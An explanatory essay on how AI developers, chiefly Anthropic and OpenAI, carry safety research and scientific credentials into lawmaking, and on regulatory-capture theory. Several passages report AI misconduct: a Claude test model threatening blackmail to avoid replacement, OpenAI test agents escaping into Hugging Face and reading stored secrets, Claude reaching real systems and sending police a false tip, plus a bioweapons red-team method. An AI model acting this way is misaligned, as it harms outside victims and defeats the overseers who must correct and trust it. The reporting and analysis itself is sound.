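# How AI companies use safety research and scientific credentials in policy debates

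## How company research and researchers reach lawmakers

Companies that train and sell advanced AI models also research the dangers of those models. Their staff test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and publish some of their findings. Company executives and scientists then take the results to legislators, officials and reporters to argue for or against laws. Demand for such advice rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic who then led its policy team, wrote in an online comment in early 2023 that more and more of the team's work was answering policymakers who had approached it.

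Developers can test a model before anyone outside has access to it, so for a time they know things about it that nobody else can. They also earn money from it, which gives them a conflict of interest, meaning that a financial or career stake could bias their judgment, whether or not it does. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, that industry influence on policymakers has produced a policy against the public interest. Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, an article for Fortune, that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Huang accuses Amodei of scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie". Knowing who pays whom is enough to establish a conflict of interest, but establishing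 capture requires showing that the influence changed a policy and that the public was worse off as a result, which means tracing how a finding gets from a laboratory into a rule.

### From a biology test to a White House commitment

In early 2023 Anthropic set out to learn whether its language models could help somebody make a biological weapon. It used a red team, a group that deliberately looks for harmful uses or failures of a model, and consulted Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, for specialist knowledge. Gryphon's executive chair gave the fullest public description of the method in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023). He told a Senate forum that his staff had written several dozen questions covering the whole path from choosing a pathogen to timing an attack. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model can answer the same question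 differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. The team also tested versions representing the models of several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse.

Anthropic gave its own account in a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), saying it had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring. It reported that the models sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected the danger to become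 real in two to three years. It also found that training changes and output filters reduced harmful answers.

By the time Anthropic published the post on July 26, 2023, it had already briefed US officials and private research institutes behind closed doors. The Biden administration had announced voluntary commitments by seven companies on July 21, and Amodei had testified on July 25 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

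Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, spent about a page telling the senators that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that in two to three years there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place. He described the results only in general terms and offered any interested senator a private briefing, saying that everyone the company had briefed so far had found them disquieting. Some companies had committed the previous Friday to testing their models, and he asked for legislation that would make testing mandatory and require models to pass before release. He accepted that this might slow the whole industry down.

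The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists five senators as attending. Newspapers and television carried a shorter version of the warning to people who were not there. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported Amodei's fear that AI could be used to create dangerous viruses "in as little as two years". That sentence gives only the near end of his range and omits his condition about safeguards. Fox News stayed closer to the testimony and quoted his description of the six-month study, including the phrase "world-class biosecurity experts".

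The commitments themselves were narrower than either version. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise internal and external red-teaming of major new models, with significant attention to several kinds of risk. The first on the list is biological, chemical and radiological risk: "the ways in which systems can lower barriers to entry for weapons development". The text contains no forecast and no estimate of the size of the effect. The companies also commit to publishing a report on every significant new model, including the results of their safety tests so far as they can responsibly disclose them.

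It seems most likely that Anthropic's test was one of several influences on that wording, and that its private briefings to officials probably counted for more than anything the public could read. Anthropic wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments, and it had briefed officials on the biology results. Months earlier, Clark had described red teaming as a great idea to push to policymakers because it was "shovel ready" for the systems of the day. But a post written five days after the announcement cannot establish that the test influenced the wording. Amodei himself pointed out that the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023, and six other companies had to agree to the same sentence.

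In December 2023, more than four months after the companies signed the commitment with the phrase about lower barriers, Casagrande told the Senate forum that nobody had yet run experiments large enough to determine whether AI lowers the barriers to misusing biology more than ordinary information technology does. RAND and Gryphon had run a small experiment in which teams planned an attack on paper. The teams with a language model planned the operational side significantly better than the teams with only the internet, but the scientific side no better. Casagrande called the result preliminary because so few teams took part. This uncertainty doesn't make the commitment a mistake, since the companies promised to look for the effect, but a reader would have been wrong to take the wording as established fact.

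Casagrande was also a skilled presenter. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) recounts that he once brought a small black box holding a dozen test tubes to brief officials at the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

The commitments were voluntary, and the administration described them as a first step towards binding rules. President Biden later ordered companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Donald Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House was again working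 to strengthen safeguards against biological attack, after staffing cuts had depleted the government's expertise in the field.

### Why most of this research skips journal review

Little of AI companies' safety research goes through peer review, in which a scientific journal sends a manuscript to other specialists who can demand changes or advise the editor to reject it. Companies publish some of it in blog posts like the one above and some as preprints, which are research papers made public before, or without, peer review. Much of it appears in system cards, in which a developer reports tests of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

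Speed is one reason companies publish research without waiting for peer review. The preprint *AI and the future of academic peer review* summarises studies that found long publication delays and a reviewing burden that falls on a small minority of scholars. A system card is most useful on the day the model comes out, and the 2023 commitments tie the companies' reports to releases. In July 2023, Anthropic thought it was looking at a danger two or three years away, and review at a slow journal could have taken up much of that time.

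Secrecy matters at least as much, because a reviewer would need the questions and the model's answers to check the biology study properly, and Anthropic wanted to keep both from circulating. Some tests also lose their value once published, because the answers may end up in a later model's training data. Clark told Goldman that he trusted certain hacking tests because they had never appeared anywhere, so no model could have learned them in advance. But outsiders can't check whether those tests are good, since they can't see them.

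Companies also have little incentive to submit their research for peer review. University researchers need journal articles for their careers, but a company that wants a lawmaker's attention can ask for a meeting, and congressional committees do not require witnesses' research to be peer reviewed.

Unreviewed work can still be good. According to the same preprint, reviewers often disagree with each other, and the review system is biased by institutional prestige, among other things. But without review, readers lose a check by someone who has seen the details and does not work for the company. In its 2023 post, Anthropic mentions quantitative evaluations but gives no scores, and it names none of the experts. Most readers could only take the company's word or rely on the reaction of officials who had seen more.

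Unreviewed work also reaches Congress, sometimes through intermediaries. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, testified to a House subcommittee about the security risks of AI (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). To support his point that recent models continued a long trend rather than breaking with it, he cited a preprint that had forecast scores on a software engineering test about a year ahead and was largely right. He also cited a blog post in which the browser maker Mozilla describes work with Anthropic's red team. System cards can also have quick effects. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model and briefing the government on its hacking abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) describes this sequence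 with approval.

### From an incident report to a hearing

The biology case went through the executive branch, but a later case with better-documented dates shows how company research reaches Congress. On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign in which, it concluded, a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, the company's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations. The Wall Street Journal covered it the same day. On November 26 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Amodei asking him to testify, and two of its subcommittees held the hearing on December 17, less than five weeks after the report was published. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, appeared for the company.

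The committee's letter relied on a single account of the attack, written by the company whose product the attackers had used. Eleven of its twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites the Journal's story about it. The chairmen repeated Anthropic's estimate that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and its conclusion that this was the first documented attack of its kind. They were more careful with the qualifications than the newspaper had been in 2023, and noted that Claude had sometimes overstated its progress or made up credentials.

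At the hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham discussed the incident and then asked Congress to codify and expand the government's testing of models. He also called for better channels for sharing intelligence about misuse and for keeping advanced computing power from China. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* describes members concentrating on the Anthropic report. Witnesses from Google and two smaller firms joined Graham in asking for better information-sharing, and the subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, hinted at a working group, according to Axios.

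Political scientists would call this agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems, measures and remedies policymakers discuss. It is easier to document than influence over the text of a law, and it may often matter more. A company's disclosure can also set an agenda that the company did not choose. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic reported that their models had caused security breaches. In response, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, called for hearings and said "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported. She was already a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

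Some company research enters the record through witnesses' answers to written questions that members send after a hearing. In 2025, one member asked how urgent a threat was posed by models like R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The member contrasted R1 with American models "like Claude", which the member described as consistently refusing the same requests. Clark (2025) based his answer on an analysis by Anthropic's red team. Anthropic may well have been right about R1, but it was reporting to Congress on a competitor's product based on its own tests.

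Google's witnesses tend to come from security operations. Royal Hansen testified at the December hearing as the vice president whose engineers protect Google's users (*Testimony of Royal Hansen*, 2025). Sandra Joyce testified the following June as head of the company's threat intelligence group, and told members that her team builds "the most complete threat picture to disrupt adversaries" (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026).

 

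### Where the research sits inside the company

Anthropic's policy staff contributed to research from early on. In his 2023 comment, Clark wrote that he and Deep Ganguli, of the company's Societal Impacts team, had more or less co-written a paper on how AI systems change as they grow, and that the policy team was "briefing out" its argument. When he showed Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, he broke its safeguards in front of the members by getting it to engage with a question about making rabies airborne. He said the team aimed to give impartial advice, including points that did not favour Anthropic. He also said he expected policymakers, as the stakes rose, to give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so.

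The Frontier Red Team, which Graham helped to found in 2022, made the link formal. In September 2025 it had about 15 researchers. Goldman found it unusual because it belonged to the policy division, under Clark, while Anthropic's other safety and security teams answered to technical leaders, and because it had an explicit mandate to publicise its findings. It did so through its own blog and a talk at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes the team's job as turning technical findings into useful evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

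Clark told Goldman that the placement was a "very intentional decision". The team existed to produce evidence for the company's own choices and for public debate, and he hoped that publishing it would draw other people into work on the same risks. He called safety the primary motive, though he expected a far larger market for AI to follow eventually. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought the arrangement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed "how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Clark and Weedon both think the research helps the company, but they disagree about how much that should trouble anyone.

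The team's results also constrain Anthropic's own releases, so the team does not exist only for publicity. Its assessments led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, as a precaution in case it could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI uses red-team results in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations. Goldman reported that the red teams at both companies sit closer to technical security and research. Her comparison leaves out Meta and Microsoft, but both signed the 2023 commitments and so took on the same duties to red-team their models and publish reports.

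In March 2026, Anthropic combined its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams into a new Anthropic Institute, which it promised would report candidly on what only the builders of frontier systems can see. Clark gave up the policy post to lead the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over a separate Public Policy team, which was about to open a Washington office. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute had about 30 people and that the policy team had tripled in size during 2025. Clark told her that Anthropic had always seen safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center", because customers buy trust.

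Although the researchers formally no longer answer to the head of policy, the people who run the research still argue for laws. Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* reports that Graham called for such standards in a television interview in July 2026. In October, Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that leaving AI companies without robust legislation was like letting a race car loose at night without brakes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

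### Credentials, and what witnesses must disclose

The people who present findings to lawmakers usually bring scientific credentials too, most visibly their degrees. The titles of Amodei's and Casagrande's statements include their doctorates. Amodei also told the senators that he was among the researchers who first documented the steady improvement of AI systems, so he spoke as a researcher as well as a chief executive. At the December 2025 hearing, Ogles mentioned Graham's Oxford doctorate and Rhodes scholarship when introducing him. This was partly routine, since Ogles also read out the other witnesses' degrees, including a master's in taxation.

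Companies can also borrow standing from universities and from government:

- Tarun Chhabra testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 under two titles. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, appears as Anthropic's head of national security and as a visiting fellow of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford.
- The Anthropic Institute's first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School.
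- Clark's suggestions to policymakers in 2023 drew on a plan for government monitoring of AI that he had written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone.
- In July 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security with former senators, former senior defence officials and nuclear experts.

Open letters work similarly. Amodei reminded the senators that he had signed a public statement on the long-term risks of AI with other chief executives and prominent academics. Two of those academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were testifying beside him. Scientific standing also helps the other side of the argument. Yann LeCun, whom Goldman identified in 2025 as chief scientist of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, has argued that catastrophic risks are overblown and that current models are "dumber than a cat". His position at Meta gave him the same kind of conflict of interest as Amodei.

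The House's disclosure rule for witnesses suits company employees poorly, because it puts their qualifications on the public record but not the size of their financial stake. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), witnesses from outside government must submit a curriculum vitae. They must also list related federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments over the past 36 months, and any role as a director, officer or other fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject. On his form, Graham names Anthropic as the body he represents, reports no such grants, contracts or payments, and describes the company's testing agreements with the US and British governments as unpaid. The form does not require employees to state their salary or any shares they hold in their employer.

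## The case for developers' research in policymaking

Defenders of company research accept that developers have a stake in the outcome. They think lawmakers should listen anyway, because developers know things that nobody else does and publish some findings that embarrass them. Amodei also claims that when a leading company discloses its problems, it puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, and legislators can then make disclosure mandatory.

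### What only a developer can see

A developer has sole access to its model before release, sees what customers do with its products, and holds the logs when something goes wrong. Anthropic set up its Institute to report what it learns from this position. Clark had made a similar offer in an interview with Axios (2024) between meetings on Capitol Hill, saying that the company wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who generate information and pass it on. He said part of the aim was to show lawmakers why the government needed its own understanding of the technology, and he wanted ample funding for the federal standards institute.

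Outsiders can't answer some questions, such as how much AI is speeding up AI development, by studying a public product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to publishing more detail on how AI tools had accelerated its work. Lawmakers who want to regulate that acceleration have to get the figures from the companies, either through voluntary disclosure or through a law that requires it.

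In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for regulating AI in stages, as evidence about its risks accumulates. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write stricter, better-targeted rules. By June 2026 he thought that "the risks are clearly here", and he called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. When discussing jobs, he concedes that governments have economic data that Anthropic lacks.

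A company can have access to evidence without having looked at it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

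Secrecy also weakens the argument that developers have privileged access to evidence. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company told members of the House that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. Casar (2026), a Democratic member, replied by letter that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. Companies can choose to share such records. OpenAI gave two outside research groups about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity around the attack. Privileged access is therefore a strong reason to make companies' records available to outsiders, but a much weaker reason to accept the companies' interpretation of them.

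### When bad news deserves extra belief

If a company's alarming safety results are statements against its own interest, its stake in the product makes them more believable. American courts apply similar reasoning to second-hand statements. They usually exclude them, but make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the remark was so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. Historians likewise tend to trust an awkward fact more when the writer reporting it had reason to leave it out.

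The best-known candidate is a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It frequently threatened to expose the affair. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. In a January 2026 essay excerpted by Lockwood, Amodei cited the episode as evidence of good faith. He wrote that system cards took effort the company could have spent on "maximal commercial advantage", and that it had publicised the most worrying behaviour "more loudly".

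Critics could reply that a warning of danger also advertises a model's power, so it may not hurt the company. A model that schemes to save itself sounds clever. The blackmail result also soon stopped being bad news about Anthropic in particular. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the company was saying by November 2025 that almost all the popular models it had tested from other developers also attempted blackmail, and that Claude had stopped after some changes. CBS also observed that the company's warnings had not stopped it from gaining customers. Anthropic might have grown faster without the disclosure, but nobody has documented a loss.

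The objection that developers' warnings also promote their products is strongest when the warnings are about what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a conference that the world must "get ready" for AI that can exploit weaknesses in websites. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported that the remark was prompted by Anthropic's discovery that Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic sells AI that writes software, so the warning was also a claim about how capable its product is. The warning may well have been accurate, and outsiders have since examined it, but it is not more credible because it is frightening.

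Anthropic did give something up by withholding the model. In October 2026 Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, with a list of choices that he said had cost Anthropic money. He wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and agreed that the choices were costly, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

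### Admissions that hurt

Some disclosures do little to help a company sell its products. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report admitting that its monitoring had failed to alert its researchers to the Hugging Face attack, and that it had missed early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. These findings would not encourage customers to trust OpenAI with their data.

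OpenAI's first announcement, in July, was more mixed. FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) quotes it as describing "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the self-damaging remarks in a confession, and that the other remarks are no more credible for appearing beside them. A lawmaker could read a safety report in the same way, giving extra weight to the failed monitoring and treating "state-of-the-art" like any other product claim.

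On July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had reached real computer systems. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. This explanation needs to be considered separately because it admits a flaw in the test, which is damaging for a company whose standing depends on good testing.

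Anthropic's account of the cause then became less favourable to itself. It had written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked back the letter, which Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, which its first review had missed (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). The first admission was therefore good evidence that something had gone wrong but poor evidence of why. The milder diagnosis suited the company and deserved no more trust than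 any other statement in its own favour.

Delays are harder to classify. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks "to improve its security and alignment", in a post reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a close race. But outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have begun, and Amodei used the same post to promote a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, so the delay also served as an argument for that limit. OpenAI has used a pause in a similar way. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI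 sound alarm on AI safety*.

It also matters whether a company had a choice about disclosing an incident. OpenAI claimed responsibility for the Hugging Face attack five days after the victim made the breach public, when staying silent would have been risky. Anthropic began its own review only after OpenAI's disclosure, as Common Dreams' *Anthropic Discloses Hacking Incidents Amid Alarm Over OpenAI Autonomous Cyberattacks* noted. If the facts are likely to come out anyway, disclosing them early may do the company the least harm.

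The admissions still had consequences. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reported that 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, calling for hearings. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the White House announced the same day that AI companies must notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

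Warnings about a model's power may sometimes be bad for business too. Fortune (2026) reported that both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had softened their messages about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. They may have changed their minds, and Amodei's June essay still gave a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss. But if predicting mass unemployment were simply good advertising, they probably would not have toned it down before a share sale.

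### The value of a neutral authority

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in his December 2025 essay *Anthropic Against Itself* that a leading developer can credibly identify and explain a "warning shot", a small disaster or near miss that could move politicians to act before a larger one. Tracing a cyberattack or a biological attack to AI is difficult, and after a near miss somebody has to explain what could have happened. He thinks a leading developer is credible in this role because it sees how people use its models and has "some incentive against crying wolf". He expects the role to become more important if companies keep their most capable models for internal use.

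Leicht worried that Anthropic also campaigns for particular laws and had kept its distance from the Trump administration. He expected opponents who dispute the company's view of the facts to give less weight to any finding that supports its legislation. Anthropic would then have a reason to publish something more alarming to compensate, which would invite more suspicion, and this could happen even if every finding were accurate. He thought critics had somewhat exaggerated their suspicions of Clark's strategy of first winning transparency and then using the results to ask for more, since anyone who believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to help their case. He still advised Anthropic to do less advocacy and political positioning, and to protect the role that only a frontier developer can fill.

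The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht infers it from public attacks on the company and does not measure how lawmakers react. The espionage report of November 2025 is one of his three examples of disclosures and decisions that drew such attacks, yet the House Committee on Homeland Security relied almost entirely on that report when it summoned Amodei. This suggests that at least some lawmakers did not discount the company's findings much. Even if Anthropic gave up advocacy, the larger conflict of interest would remain, because it would still be selling the models it reported on. Leicht also admits that a change of course would bring very little benefit for a few years, a serious drawback for a company that expects AI to transform society within that time.

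In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay alongside a legislative proposal on model testing, and promised substantial financial backing for the company's policy plans.

### Setting a norm for rivals

Amodei combines research with advocacy because of what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz quotes his fullest description of it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. A law can then cover any company that still hasn't adopted the practice. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said in January 2026 that the place to start was legislation requiring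 every frontier developer to follow the transparency practices.

In the clearest recent example, Amodei pledged on September 12, 2026, to give outside evaluators, who test models or check safety claims independently of the developer, the kind of access that employees have. In less than a day, Altman called this "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded about Amodei's wider call to slow development. He wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

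Older examples are less certain. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies all followed within a few months of its adoption. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed their similar frameworks in parallel, under the same regulatory pressures. The order of events can't show whether Anthropic's policy prompted theirs. Even Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks before he endorsed Amodei's essay.

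Norms can also be weak. In spring 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitment to report on significant new models. Goldman feared that the backlash over Claude's blackmail would make rivals even less forthcoming. Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to lead this race, and so pushes its rivals to build more powerful models while encouraging them to be careful.

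### What should follow if the case is right

Amodei has accepted that outsiders should be able to check at least part of the case. When CBS News asked him about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", he answered that some things "just can be verified now" while others would depend on the future. If developers are reporting honestly on what only they can see, outside evaluators with the same access should mostly confirm their findings, including the flattering ones about how capable the models are. Companies should also welcome evaluators they did not choose. The early signs of this are mixed. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, while promising wide-ranging access to a group that had reviewed the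 OpenAI incidents. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that agency and wanted to choose their own evaluators.

If the case is right, companies will also support rules that bind them. Amodei's request that the government have the power to block models is consistent with this, since officials could use that power against Claude. A company's support for a disclosure law is weaker evidence if the company already publishes the documents the law requires. A company's position is most informative when the rule would have stopped or delayed something it wanted to do.

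## The charge that safety warnings protect the leading companies

Critics of the leading AI developers think these companies issue warnings because frightening research helps persuade lawmakers to pass rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Such rules would restrict the leading companies too, but would help them by restricting their rivals more. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge in October 2025 in reply to a post by Clark. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic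 of "regulatory capture"*.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was at first less sure of the motive. In January 2026 he asked why chief executives and people with doctorates were describing the end of the world to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". When an interviewer asked if he meant regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. By July he was saying that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage" (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). LeCun accuses companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

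Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, shares the suspicion but favors public regulation. He said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that governments should not let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". He points to the European Union's AI Act, which makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them and report serious incidents, and he would add competition rules to stop companies locking customers in. Even if the charge is true, it doesn't settle whether AI needs regulating. Sacks and Huang take it as a reason to regulate less, while von Thun takes it as a reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

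### Why an industry might ask for rules

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power in four main ways: to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Established firms often prefer barriers to entry over cash, because newcomers will enter the industry to share the cash. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies, he thought, because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out about them, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign.

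Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. The limits had a respectable purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railways also wanted them because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear. The data fitted all three predictions, and for four-wheel trucks these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. Concern for the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

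Stigler overstated his case. Sam Peltzman, his former student, pointed out fifty years later that industries had fought the environmental and worker-safety laws of the 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's amended version of the theory, in which an industry often resists the creation of a regulator but, once it loses, has a prominent role in what the regulator does. Peltzman also thought that rules with real benefits could favour large firms. Big drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010. By this account, AI developers who ask for regulation are unusual, and the greater danger may come after a law passes, when the regulator depends on them for information and its staff perhaps for future jobs.

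*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains how moral campaigners can help companies get the rules they want. Its example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays in some parts of the United States. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't have to coordinate. Baptists gave politicians a public reason to support the laws, and bootleggers gave them money.

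Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that bootleggers care most about the details of a rule. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Eastern producers of dirty coal celebrated because their western rivals had lost an advantage, and most environmental groups celebrated too. Yandle's theory explains why a rule takes a wasteful or anticompetitive form, but it can't show that the problem behind the rule is imaginary, and coal smoke was in fact harmful.

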